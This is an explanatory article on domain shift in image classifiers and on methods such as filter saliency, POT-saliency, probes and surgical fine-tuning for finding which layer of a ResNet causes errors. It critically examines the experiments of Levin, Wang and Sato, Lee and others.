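# Domain shift in image classification and the network layers that cause errors

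## Distribution shift, network layers and what it means for a layer to cause an error

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tench" or "goldfish". It is usually a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps (layers) whose numerical settings (weights) are learned from labelled example pictures. The classifier tends to work well on pictures that resemble the training examples and less well on others. For example, accuracy can fall when a hospital replaces its scanner or snow settles on a camera lens, even though the program hasn't changed. The training pictures come from the source distribution, the pictures the classifier sees in use come from the target distribution, and any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

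Because a network's layers run in sequence, people naturally look for the one that caused an error. Finding it could also make the network easier to fix, since a small number of newly labelled pictures might be enough to retrain that layer while leaving the others unchanged. However, "the layer that caused the error" has no agreed meaning. Researchers use this phrase, or similar ones, in at least five senses, which can pick out different layers of the same network.

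### From pixels to a label

ResNet-18 is a convenient example. It belongs to a family of networks that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Newer designs called transformers have replaced ResNets in much of computer vision since 2021, but a good deal of the work on locating errors in layers still uses ResNets.

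The input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so 150,528 numbers. Before they enter the network, the standard software rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts a fixed mean for each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, according to the documentation of PyTorch's *resnet18*, a widely used implementation. A mistake in this step produces no error message.

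The first layer is a convolution, which uses small grids of weights called filters. *Lecture 5* of a Stanford course on computer vision (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a filter slides over the image. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. In ResNet-18, each first-layer filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 147 weights, and moves two pixels at a time. It therefore produces a 112 by 112 grid of numbers, called a channel, and the layer's 64 filters produce 64 channels. Each filter in the next convolution spans all 64 channels (3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights), and filters in later convolutions likewise span all the channels they receive. First-layer filters often come to respond to edges at a particular angle or to contrasting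 colours. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters, though it gets harder to see what they do.

After each convolution comes batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed as a way to speed up training. For a value x in some channel it computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that training adjusts. During training μ and σ² come from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards they are fixed, at values estimated from the training images. So a finished ResNet-18 carries, for each channel of each convolution, a small record of what normal looked like on the source distribution, and it goes on subtracting and dividing by those numbers whatever images arrive later.

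The next step is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Without a nonlinear function like this between them, consecutive convolutions would be equivalent to one linear operation, and extra depth would add very little. ReLU also destroys information, since −1 and −5 both become 0.

The remaining convolutions come in four groups of consecutive layers. Here, "block" means one of these groups. He and colleagues use "building block" for a smaller unit, which in this network is a pair of convolutions.

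| Part | Convolutions | Filters in each | Output grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | one, 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 |
| conv2_x | four, 3×3 | 64 | 56×56 |
| conv3_x | four, 3×3 | 128 | 28×28 |
| conv4_x | four, 3×3 | 256 | 14×14 |
| conv5_x | four, 3×3 | 512 | 7×7 |
| final layer | none | none | 1,000 class scores |

As the grids shrink and the number of channels grows, the network gradually loses spatial detail and gains information about what the image shows. Shortcut connections run past each pair of convolutions and add the pair's input to its output. Each pair therefore computes a correction to its input, and part of the signal always bypasses it, which is a reason for caution in attributing an error to a single convolution.

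At the end, the network averages each of the 512 channels over its 7 by 7 grid. The final linear layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of those averages, one per class, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. PyTorch lists 11,689,512 adjustable numbers for the whole network and an accuracy of 69.758% on ImageNet, which means that about three in ten pictures get the wrong label even without distribution shift.

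### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

The loss measures how wrong the network is on one picture. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases slightly while the others stay fixed. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, computing the gradient on a batch of pictures (He and colleagues used 256) and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

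A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the current weights, so a weight with a steep gradient may still be a poor place to make a large correction.

Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights, using images from the target distribution. An engineer can fine-tune every layer, or freeze most layers and train only the others. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) use the term "surgical fine-tuning" for training one block or a few neighbouring layers while the rest stay frozen.

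### Three kinds of shift

Lee and colleagues also sort shifts by what has changed. An input-level shift changes the pixels but not the content, as when frost or heavy noise covers a photograph of a frog. A feature-level shift keeps the same classes but introduces different subtypes. For example, the class "vegetables" might consist of cucumbers and cauliflowers in the source images and artichokes in the target images. An output-level shift changes how features relate to labels. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear against water, so a network can score well by classifying the background, but it will then label a duck in front of a forest as a landbird. The target set has equal numbers of each bird on each background, so the background does not help predict the label.

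One might guess from the three names that the remedy for an input-level shift lies in the early layers and the remedy for an output-level shift lies in the late ones. This guess needs testing, because the level describes what happened to the data and experimenters assign it by judgement. For example, Lee and colleagues reason that the shift between medical images from different hospitals is close to the input level because the lighting differs. This is plausible, but nobody measured it independently.

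Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* ("OOD" stands for out of distribution), classify shifts differently. They distinguish input noise, changes of style in natural images, changes in the probability of a label given the image, and subpopulation shifts, where the proportions of groups change. They treat Waterbirds as a subpopulation shift, whereas Lee and colleagues put it at the output level and use "subpopulation" for the vegetable case. Because the word covers two kinds of shift, a claim about "subpopulation shifts" means little unless the reader knows which datasets it is based on.

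"Domain shift" usually means that the target images come from a different kind of source, as when a network trained on scanned digits is used on house numbers from street photographs. Pixels, shapes and surroundings all change together in that example, so the three levels can't be separated.

### Five senses of "the layer that caused it"

One approach starts from a single misclassified picture. It computes the gradient of the loss against the correct label and looks for weights where that gradient is unusual. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, describe these parameters as responsible for the erroneous decision. Because some filters have large gradients on nearly every picture, their score, filter saliency, compares a filter's gradient with its own normal range. Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, found that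 the resulting ranking still has a bias related to the depth of the layer. The method needs the correct label but no retraining. It establishes sensitivity, meaning that a small change in these weights would have moved the loss more than such a change normally does.

In a second sense, a layer causes an error if its activations, the numbers it outputs, drift apart between source and target images. Ioffe and Szegedy had already extended the idea of a shifted input to individual layers, since each layer has its own input distribution, produced by the layers before it. Measuring drift doesn't require labels. When the source images are no longer available, the means and variances stored by batch normalisation can serve as a reference for each layer's normal activations. One weakness of this approach is that a layer can inherit drift from earlier layers. If conv1 outputs odd values, conv2_x may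 do so too, even though nothing is wrong with its weights. Some drift is also harmless, because later layers give no weight to the direction in which the values moved.

In the third sense, which is based on repair, a layer caused the error if changing that layer alone removes the error. Surgical fine-tuning is the usual test. This sense is closest to the everyday meaning of a cause, and it is what an engineer cares about, but testing it requires labelled target images and a training run for each candidate layer. A failed run is also hard to interpret, because there may be no setting of that layer that would help, or a few hundred images may have been too few to find one.

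The fourth sense uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the output of one layer while the network stays frozen. For each image, layer l outputs a list of numbers r, from which a linear probe computes class scores Wr + b, with W and b fitted to labelled examples. The probe's accuracy shows how much class information a weighted sum can extract at that depth. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reported that on ordinary data the classes become steadily easier to separate from layer to layer. A fall in probe accuracy between layers on shifted images departs from this pattern, and the error can be attributed to the layer after which the probe can no longer recover the class. Uselis and Oh find that earlier layers often generalise better than the last one under shift.

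Class information that is not "readable" may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover, though a larger probe might. The result also depends on which images the researchers use to fit the probe. If the class information has only moved to different channels, a probe trained on source images fails, but one trained on target images can still recover it.

In the fifth sense, a layer causes an error because someone deliberately altered it, so the fault's location is known rather than inferred. Researchers can then test whether a method finds that layer. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, plant faults of the kind that occur when engineers move a model between systems. In one, they flip a layer's filters vertically and horizontally, and a second flip restores the original weights. When a network misclassifies a photograph taken in fog,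 there is no planted fault to check the method's answer against. Success on planted faults is evidence about the method, but it applies to natural shifts only to the extent that they resemble the planted faults.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Two layers are enough to show how these senses come apart. Let an image be two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), and let the network be

f(x) = v · ReLU(Bx).

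In this example, the first layer is B = (1, 0), which uses only the first pixel, and the last layer is v = 10. For the image (0.8, 0.3), the first layer gives 0.8 and the output is 8, which happens to be the correct answer.

Now suppose a fault upstream halves every pixel value. The image arrives as (0.4, 0.15), the first layer gives 0.4, and the output is 4 instead of 8. Doubling B to (2, 0) restores the output to 8, and so does doubling v to 20. Both repairs are exact for every image because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. For the same reason, multiplying B and v by any two positive factors whose product is 2, such as 4 and one half, also works. In the sense of repair, then, there is no fact about which layer is at fault. Drift doesn't identify one either, since the values are half their normal size at every stage from the pixels onwards.

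The gradient does not settle which layer to repair, and which layer has the larger gradient depends on how the weights are scaled. With the loss ½(f − 8)², the gradient on the darkened image is (−16, −6) for B and −1.6 for v, which seems to point to the first layer. The same network with B = (10, 0) and v = 1 gives identical outputs for all images, but its gradient is (−1.6, −0.6) for B and −16 for v, which seems to point to the second. Dividing each gradient by the size of the weights, a ratio that Lee and colleagues try out for choosing layers, makes this reversal larger in this example. Comparing each gradient with its own usual range removes the dependence on scaling, because the range changes by the same factor as the gradient. This comparison still can't single out one layer to repair, since repairing either will work.

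A different fault can be repaired in only one of the two layers. Suppose the two pixels arrive in the wrong order, so that (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0.8). The first layer then passes on 0.3, which comes from the pixel that should not count, and the output is 3 instead of 8. Changing B to (0, 1) corrects the output for every image, but no change to v can do so, because different images can now give the same value at the first layer. A second image, (0.2, 0.3), should give 2, but after the swap it also gives 0.3 at the first layer, so v would have to be about 26.7 for the first image and about 6.7 for the second. A probe could recover the right answer from the pixels but not from the output of the first layer.

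Even this conclusion depends on the data. If the second pixel were always exactly half the first, the swapped signal would contain all the information needed, and setting v = 20 would repair the network. Lee and colleagues prove more general results like this for two-layer networks, including the opposite case, where only the last layer can be repaired.

The tie in the halving example also generally breaks if batch normalisation with a nonzero stored mean is added between B and ReLU. The normalisation subtracts the full mean from a halved value, so the result is not half the original, and doubling v generally fails to correct it. Doubling B still works, and so does halving the stored mean and standard deviation, which changes neither B nor v. Networks like ResNet-18 store these statistics after every convolution, so the candidates for "the layer at fault" include statistics that ordinary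 gradient steps never adjust.

### The same disagreements in trained networks

Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of the last layer of a trained 26-layer ResNet and then fine-tuned one part at a time. Accuracy reached 91.8% when they fine-tuned the damaged last layer and 92.0% when they fine-tuned the third block, which was intact. This difference is well within the error bars of about half a point, so anyone who looked for the fault only by comparing these repairs would have been as likely to pick the intact block as the damaged layer.

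The layers with the largest gradients may also not be the ones where retraining fixes the errors. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reports gradient norms (the overall size of the gradient in each layer) on 452 test images that one network had misclassified. The norm was 10.56 in a middle group of layers and 0.86 in the final layer, a twelvefold difference, and the paper flags three parts of the network as problem layers. The third had a norm only 1.15 times that of the next layer down, so little separated it from a layer that was not flagged. These were raw norms, so they have the weakness shown in the two-layer example. In its subtitle, the paper reports an "exhaustive negative result" on choosing layers to retrain.

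Some errors come from a fault that is not in any layer. When software supplies the colour channels in the order blue, green, red to a network trained on red, green, blue, the network's weights are unchanged. Li and colleagues point out that reordering the colour slices of the filters in the first layer, conv1, to match the input still corrects the problem. For a photographic negative, a similar edit flips the sign of those filters and corrects the stored means of the batch normalisation that follows. This correction is exact except at the image border, where padding interferes. If a layer counts as the cause of an error whenever editing it repairs the error, conv1 is the cause in both cases, even though the experimenters changed only the input.

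## ImageNet errors without a shift: ranking the filters behind a mistake

A network also makes mistakes on pictures that closely resemble its training data. No domain shift explains these mistakes, so the search for a cause has to start from the misclassified picture. Levin and colleagues do this with parameter saliency, which is called filter saliency when applied to whole convolutional filters. They test it on ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18 with the same sequence of blocks and more than 20,000 filters.

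### From gradients to a ranking

The calculation needs a picture x and its correct label y. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss for every weight. The method keeps the absolute values and averages them over each filter. For filter k with n weights, this gives

s(x, y)ₖ = (1/n) · Σ |∂L/∂θᵢ|,

where L is the loss and the sum runs over the filter's weights θᵢ. Without the absolute value, positive and negative gradients in the same filter would cancel. The price is that the score doesn't show which way a weight should move.

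The last step compares the filter with itself on other pictures:

ŝ(x, y)ₖ = (s(x, y)ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ.

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's score over a validation set (labelled pictures kept out of training). They are unrelated to the mean and variance that batch normalisation stores. Training pictures are unsuitable because a fully trained network has gradients close to zero on them. The result, filter saliency, is how many standard deviations a filter's gradient is above its usual size.

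Take two invented filters with four weights each:

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on this picture | 0.02, −0.06, 0.01, −0.03 | 0.004, −0.002, 0.005, −0.001 |
| Average absolute gradient | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Usual mean | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Usual standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| Filter saliency | 0.2 | 4 |

The early filter's raw gradient is ten times the late filter's, but it is about that large on most pictures. The late filter's gradient is three times its own average, so it ranks first after standardisation. Levin and colleagues found the same imbalance in ResNet-50, where early filters have larger raw gradients on average than deep ones. They suggest several reasons: edges and textures occur in almost every picture, early layers have fewer filters, so each does more of the layer's work, and a change near the input affects everything after it. A ranking by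 raw gradient would therefore tend to return the same early filters for every error.

The ranking doesn't depend much on using the plain gradient. Levin and colleagues also searched for the small change to all weights that changes the loss most, and ranked filters by how much their weights changed. On a sample of 100 pictures, the two methods shared 95% of their top 100 filters on average.

Misclassified pictures have higher filter saliency than correctly classified ones. Levin and colleagues take this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning, but much of it probably follows from the definition of the loss. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gave that class. At p = 0.99 this is −0.01, and at p = 0.04 it is −0.96. Backpropagation computes the gradients of all earlier weights from these output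 values, so an error tends to make them larger throughout the network, whether or not a particular filter is at fault. Which filters' saliency rises more than the rest could still be informative. In ResNet-50 these were mostly deep filters, though Wang and Sato attribute at least some of this pattern to the standardisation.

### Switching the top filters off

If the top-ranked filters are responsible for an error, removing them should help. Levin and colleagues tested this on every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassifies. For each image, they zeroed the weights of the most salient filters and the offsets in the batch normalisation that follows, so those channels carried no information about the image. They compared this with removing the same number of random filters or of the least salient filters.

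Turning off the 100 most salient filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Turning off the least salient filters did not change that confidence. Confidence in the correct class peaked with about 20 salient filters off, but the gain was below 2%, so most of the confidence that the wrong class lost must have gone to other wrong classes.

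The correction rate peaked at 12% of the pictures, with around 30 filters turned off, and then declined. Removing random filters corrected fewer pictures, and removing the least salient filters corrected fewer still, though Levin and colleagues call even that number "nontrivial". In some errors, the top two classes have such close scores that almost any disturbance can swap them, so the ranking can't be credited with the whole 12%.

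Two supplementary experiments weaken the test as evidence that the salient filters are faulty. When Levin and colleagues removed salient filters for correctly classified pictures, the network's confidence also fell. For misclassified pictures, adding a little random noise to the salient filters had much the same effect as removing them. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that the output depends heavily on these filters and disturbing them weakens whichever class the network ranks first.

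### Pictures with similar profiles

A picture's saliency profile is the list of its filter saliencies. Levin and colleagues compared profiles by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, regardless of their overall size. The nearest neighbours of a misclassified picture were mostly other errors involving the same two classes, sometimes with the true and predicted classes swapped. For example, the neighbours of a great Pyrenees that ResNet-50 had labelled as a kuvasz (another large white dog) included kuvaszes labelled as great Pyrenees. Another group consisted of beagles and basset hounds photographed from a high angle or with their legs out of the frame, so the pictures did not clearly show leg length, a major difference between the breeds.

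When Levin and colleagues searched by the outputs of a late layer instead of by saliency profiles, the neighbours looked more alike, but the network had classified most of them correctly. With saliency profiles, 89.0% of the ten nearest neighbours of a correctly classified picture were also classified correctly, compared with 10.8% for a misclassified picture.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation uses the correct label. Correctly classified pictures usually have small gradients, which standardisation turns into mostly negative scores, while errors get mostly positive ones. Cosine similarity will therefore separate the two groups even if the profile contains no information about why an error happened. The match between breeds is better evidence, but the calculation partly produces that too. When the network confuses two classes, the gradient enters it mainly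 through the scores of those two classes, whichever one is correct.

The profiles seem to capture different things at different depths. In VGG-19, an older convolutional network, neighbours found using early filters shared basic properties such as colour distribution, while those found using deeper filters had more abstract similarities.

### One gradient step

Levin and colleagues also tried repairing the salient filters instead of removing them. For each of more than 10,000 misclassified validation pictures, they took a single gradient step that changed only a small set of filters. A step on the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many pictures as a step on the entire network.

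Levin and colleagues treat this result as a sanity check, since the picture's own label supplied the correction. As a harder test, they checked whether the step also helped other pictures. For each training picture, they found the ten nearest neighbours among the errors on ImageNet-v2, a test set collected separately by another group, and ran the altered network on them. Updating the salient filters corrected more neighbours than updating random or least salient filters, but in every condition the network still misclassified well over half of them. They conclude that the neighbours were wrong for similar reasons and that the salient filters are responsible.

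A short calculation shows how much of this to expect anyway. Suppose the chosen filters have gradients gᵢ on the training picture and a step of size η changes each weight by −ηgᵢ. For a small step, the loss on that picture changes by about

ΔL ≈ −η · Σ gᵢ².

Filters with large gradients therefore have an advantage from the start. To correct for this, Levin and colleagues scaled up the gradients of the random and least salient filters to match those of the salient ones. The steps are then equally long, but a step of length d lowers the loss by about d times the overall size of the gradient before scaling, so updating filters with small gradients still lowers the loss less.

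For a neighbour with gradients hᵢ, the change is about −η · Σ gᵢhᵢ. The step helps if g and h mostly have the same sign, which is likely when the two pictures have the same error. If one error is the reverse of the other, the signs will tend to be opposite, so a step that moves one picture from "kuvasz" towards "great Pyrenees" should worsen the error on a kuvasz misclassified as a great Pyrenees. Filter saliency can't distinguish the two cases because it discards the sign, which may be one reason so many neighbours stayed wrong.

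The test supports the claim that salient filters are an efficient place to make a small repair, but it's much weaker evidence that the mistake arose there. Levin and colleagues report that the targeted repairs also introduced new errors.

### The shark that became a killer whale

In one example, Levin and colleagues traced a mistake from the filters back to the image. ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of a great white shark as a killer whale, and the photograph also contained a seal and a boat. To find what had triggered the ten most salient filters, they copied the saliency profile, multiplied those ten filters' scores by 100 in the copy, and calculated which pixels would do most to move the original profile towards it. The highlighted areas included the seal and the boat, and covering them changed the model's answer.

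| Version of the photograph | Great white shark | Killer whale |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.07% | 78.36% |
| Seal covered | 11.83% | 53.47% |
| Most salient parts of seal and boat covered | 43.93% | 24.24% |
| Wider salient area covered | 58.73% | 12.88% |

They also pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. Covering the seal alone left the answer wrong, so the network had not just labelled the seal instead of the shark. ImageNet's killer whale pictures often contain structures that resemble the boat, so Levin and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate the label "killer whale" with a sea animal together with something man-made. If so, the error originates in the training pictures, and the ten filters are places where the learned association strongly affects the loss.

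The saliency of those ten filters fell by 80% as the mask grew. Levin and colleagues take this to confirm that the highlighted areas drive the filters, but some of the fall comes from the network's improved prediction. The p − 1 term shrinks from −0.96 to −0.41 between the first and last rows of the table, and a smaller gradient at the output makes the gradients smaller throughout the network.

A larger experiment on many misclassified pictures gives stronger support to the pixel maps. Masking the most salient pixels outside the target object raised confidence in the correct class and lowered it in the wrong one, while masking random pixels there had no statistically significant effect. So the method can find parts of a picture that contribute to an error, but this experiment doesn't show which layer causes it.

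### A simpler rule that works better

In 2023, Wang and Sato repeated both main tests with the same pretrained ResNet-50. They compared filter saliency with their own variant, POT-saliency, which ranks filters by how improbable their gradients are. The two rankings performed almost equally on ImageNet. Switching off 50 filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by 25%, and pruning corrected up to about 12% of the errors. One gradient step on 25 filters corrected about half of the errors.

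They also found that removing random filters helped, and suggest that the random set may include some salient filters, or that losing filters may spread the network's confidence more evenly over the classes. The first explanation can't account for much of the improvement if "salient" means the top 50. By their count, ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters, so a random set of 50 would contain on average only 0.11 of a top-50 filter.

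Then they tried a much cruder method. For each error, they picked filters with high gradients from only the last block, conv5_x, and took the same single step. This beat both rankings by 5 to 10% on all their measures. They chose conv5_x partly because it holds nearly half of the filters (41%), but conv4_x has just as many, so size alone doesn't explain the choice. They were also drawing on earlier work in which retraining only the final layer had helped ImageNet networks.

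Their explanation is that training on so many varied pictures gives the network useful features, so small changes near the output are enough to use them better. That seems to me a plausible reason why late repairs work, but the gradient calculation above suggests that the way filters are selected also contributes. The crude method selects filters with large gradients, which have an advantage in a one-step test, whereas the standardised ranking can put a filter with a small but unusual gradient on top. Wang and Sato did not separate the two explanations.

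Either way, the control limits what the earlier successes can prove. As with Lee and colleagues' damaged ResNet, retraining an intact part can work as well as retraining the faulty one. A method that correctly identified a faulty filter in conv2_x could therefore score worse than one that always selected conv5_x. Nobody knows where each ImageNet error began, so the score can't show which method found the cause. A ranking that favours late filters, as filter saliency does, will score well on this test whether or not it can locate the cause of an error.

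Wang and Sato argue that when repairs to late layers are good enough, the test can't settle whether filter saliency finds the causes of errors. They therefore looked for a case in which the early filters clearly needed to change.

### Another way to divide the errors

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) studied errors that occur without a domain shift. They split a ResNet-18 into an encoder (all the convolutional layers) and a head (the final linear layer) and asked which part was wrong, but did not rank filters. As a reference, they used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that classifies a picture by comparing it with a text for each class.

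The method fits a linear map with an offset from the encoder's output to CLIP's internal representation. If CLIP's classifier recovers the right class from the mapped output, the method attributes the error to the head, since the encoder evidently preserved the class. Otherwise, it attributes the error to the encoder. The network misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. The method attributed 84 of the 145 errors to the head and 61 to the encoder.

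So more than half of these errors looked repairable at the very end of the network, which fits the success of late repairs on ImageNet. But the split depends on how accurate the fitted map is, and a poorly mapped picture would look like an encoder error.

Hu and colleagues checked the method by randomising a few weights in known places. When they spread these weights across the encoder, the method assigned 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they randomised weights in the head, it assigned 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they randomised weights in only one block of the encoder, it assigned 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the intact head. They had not expected this result, which suggests that some of the 84 "head errors" in the original network may also have begun in the encoder.

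Other recent methods still have to choose which weights to change. *FairFLRep* (2025), which aims to correct unfair predictions, combines each weight's loss gradient with its "forward impact", a measure of the weight's influence on the final decision. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) trains a second network to select which parameters to edit. The paper evaluates edits by whether they also correct similar pictures and leave unrelated predictions unchanged. The second criterion addresses the side effects that Levin and colleagues saw, but an edit that meets it can still change weights that didn't cause the mistake.

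### The need for the correct label

Filter saliency can be computed only when an image's correct label is known, because the formula contains that label. Replacing it with the network's prediction gives a different quantity. For the shark photograph, this would measure which filters could make the network more confident in "killer whale".

After deployment, the method can be used only once a person has noticed an error and supplied the right label, for instance when a radiologist corrects the model's reading of a scan. It therefore can't warn anyone that an answer is wrong. The analysis itself is quick, taking Levin and colleagues only seconds per picture on a 2018-era graphics card.

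Hu and colleagues tried to flag errors without labels by comparing each new picture's representation with patterns recorded for right and wrong answers. They report detection rates of 50% to 100% for individual classes but 16.3% overall. The overall rate can't be an average of the class rates, so it's hard to say how well the detector works.

The label can also be wrong. In one ImageNet example, the label was "passenger car" and ResNet-50 predicted "locomotive", which Levin and colleagues considered the better description. For such an image, the method ranks filters by their responsibility for a prediction that is wrong only according to the label.

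## A digit classifier trained on MNIST and used on SVHN

Wang and Sato used two digit datasets in their domain-shift experiment. MNIST contains scanned handwritten digits on a plain black background. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, with colours, printed typefaces and varied backgrounds. The ten classes are the same, but a network trained only on MNIST has had no training in separating digits from backgrounds such as walls or doors.

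The shift greatly reduces accuracy. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018) reports that ordinary training on 10,000 MNIST images gave 28.3% accuracy on SVHN, where random guessing would give about 10%.

Wang and Sato expected such errors to come from several convolutional layers, because a network trained only on MNIST has no useful features for street photographs. This is plausible, though they did not test it separately. For example, the first layer may handle colour badly. MNIST images are grey, so an experimenter may copy the grey values into all three colour inputs of a ResNet. The three colour slices of each first-layer filter then have identical gradients, so gradient steps leave the random initial differences between them unchanged. These differences have no effect on grey images but distort the response to coloured ones.

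### One gradient step on the SVHN errors

Wang and Sato trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on MNIST, because a pretrained network might already have features that worked on SVHN. They took single gradient steps on SVHN images that the network misclassified, each time changing only a small set of filters. They chose the filters by filter saliency, by their own POT-saliency, or by taking filters with high gradients from conv5_x, the crude rule that had beaten both saliency rankings on ImageNet.

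This time, the crude rule of taking a step on conv5_x filters had almost no effect on confidence in the wrong class, confidence in the correct class or the share of corrected images. Filter saliency lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 2%, and POT-saliency by up to 6%.

The reversal is consistent with the idea that some of the problem lies before conv5_x, but the effects are small. On ImageNet, one step on 25 filters corrected about half of the errors, whereas here even the best ranking left most of the confidence in the wrong digit. Some of the 6% may also have moved to other wrong digits. All three repairs were therefore weak, and the case for early layers depends on why one of them worked better than the others.

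### How POT-saliency ranks filters

Filter saliency is measured in standard deviations, whereas POT-saliency estimates how often a filter would have a gradient at least as large as the one observed. POT stands for "peaks over threshold", a method from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as once-in-a-century floods.

For each filter, the calculation finds the average absolute gradient on every image in a labelled reference set and sets a threshold T at the 90th percentile of these values. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the values above T exceed it. This distribution has two adjustable parameters, a scale α that stretches it and a shape β that determines how slowly its tail falls. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies the choice of distribution, because it shows that for a large class of distributions, the excess over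 a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution.

When the network misclassifies a new image, the method computes each filter's gradient on it. If a gradient exceeds the filter's threshold by x, the estimated probability of a value at least that large is

P ≈ 0.1 · (1 + βx/α)^(−1/β),

or 0.1 · e^(−x/α) if β is 0. The factor 0.1 is the probability of exceeding the threshold in the first place. The filter with the smallest probability comes first in the ranking, and filters below their thresholds drop out.

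Suppose two filters both exceed their thresholds by 4 and both have a scale of 1. If the first has a shape of 0.5, its probability is 0.1 × (1 + 2)^(−2), or about 0.011. If the second has a shape of 0, its probability is 0.1 × e^(−4), or about 0.0018. The first filter would have a gradient this large on about one image in 90 and the second on about one in 550, so the second ranks higher.

Wang and Sato show that filter saliency is a special case of the same idea. If every filter's gradients followed a normal distribution, a higher filter saliency would always mean a smaller tail probability, so both methods would rank the filters the same way. For example, the probability of exceeding the mean by more than two standard deviations is about 0.023, and by more than three, about 0.0013. The inequality in their Proposition 1 is reversed, but the ranking algorithm sorts the probabilities correctly,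 so the error doesn't affect the experiments.

The two orders agree whenever all the distributions have the same shape and differ only in mean and spread, even if they aren't normal. They can disagree when the shapes differ. Suppose one filter's gradients follow a normal distribution and another's follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. If the first filter's gradient is three standard deviations above its mean, the probability of a gradient at least that large is 0.0013. If the second filter's gradient is five standard deviations above its mean, the probability is e^(−6), or 0.0025. Filter saliency ranks the second filter higher because its gradient is more standard deviations above the mean, while POT-saliency ranks the first higher because its gradient is less probable.

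A weakness of POT-saliency is that it extrapolates probabilities from a fitted curve for gradients larger than any in the reference set. It fits a separate curve for each of ResNet-18's thousands of filters, and the ranking keeps only the few with the smallest probabilities. Some filters may rank at the top because their fitted tails are too short by chance.

### Why the older ranking favours late filters

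Wang and Sato found that filter saliency mostly selects filters from the last blocks. They argue that in a network with ReLU, gradients grow as they propagate back from the output to the input, unless the weights are small. Consistent with this, the mean and standard deviation of the gradients in ResNet-50 decrease gradually from conv1 to conv5_x. Filter saliency divides by the standard deviation, so the same excess over the mean gives a late filter a higher saliency.

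Gradient size can't be the whole explanation, however, because standardisation removes differences of scale. Each filter's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference images, whatever its depth. A filter appears in the top 20 unusually often only if its distribution has a different shape, with a few values very far above the mean.

Late filters may well have such distributions. A filter that responds to a particular structure matters a great deal for a few images and little for most, while an edge filter matters for nearly all of them. Wang and Sato discuss differences in shape as a source of bias in general, and they plot gradients from several layers of ResNet-50 to show that the distributions differ. But they write that the preference for late layers is "presumably" due to the division by the standard deviation, and they did not test whether size or shape produces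 it.

### The top 20 filters and the number of filters in each block

Wang and Sato counted how many of the 20 highest-ranked filters for the SVHN images came from each block. They also list how many filters each block contains (3,904 in total), but they don't compare the two sets of numbers. The third column below is calculated from their counts.

| Block | Filters | Share of all filters | Share of top 20, filter saliency | Share of top 20, POT-saliency |
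|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 1.6% | 0% | 7.5% |
| conv2_x | 256 | 6.6% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| conv3_x | 512 | 13.1% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| conv4_x | 1,024 | 26.2% | 2.5% | 31.0% |
| conv5_x | 2,048 | 52.5% | 96.0% | 40.0% |

(The published figures in the last column add up to 100.6%, slightly more than rounding can explain.)

Of 20 filters picked at random, an average of 10.5 would come from conv5_x. The number was 19.2 with filter saliency and 8 with POT-saliency. Filter saliency, the older ranking, therefore leans heavily towards the last block, even allowing for that block's size.

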